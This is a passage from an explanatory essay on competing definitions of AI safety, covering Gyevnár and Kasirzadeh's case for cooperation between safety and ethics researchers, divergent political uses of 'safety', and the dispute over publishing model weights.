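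Others hope instead that a broader definition would open up the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. The hospital study would easily qualify under that definition. In an earlier review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that tying safety to existential risk could make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

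A broad definition of safety can also conceal disagreement, since two politicians could both promise "safe AI" and then vote for rules with little in common. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which treated discrimination as part of safety, with SB 1047, a California bill that used "safety" differently.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for working together on particular problems, not for merging the communities or their philosophies. They accept that cooperation might weaken meaningful regulation in some cases, and that separate groups may explore ideas a merged field would neglect. Confrontation can also be useful, because it can expose whose evidence counts and how money shapes the debate.

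Researchers can develop better ways to check a measurement without agreeing about the risk of extinction, and the checks will work just as well for people who disagree about why they matter. Agreeing on policy is harder because some proposals conflict, such as those on whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify a model. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse open models, while ethics researchers worry about a few companies controlling closed ones. A company can release a model in stages, but eventually it has to decide whether to publish the weights, and it can't take them back afterwards.
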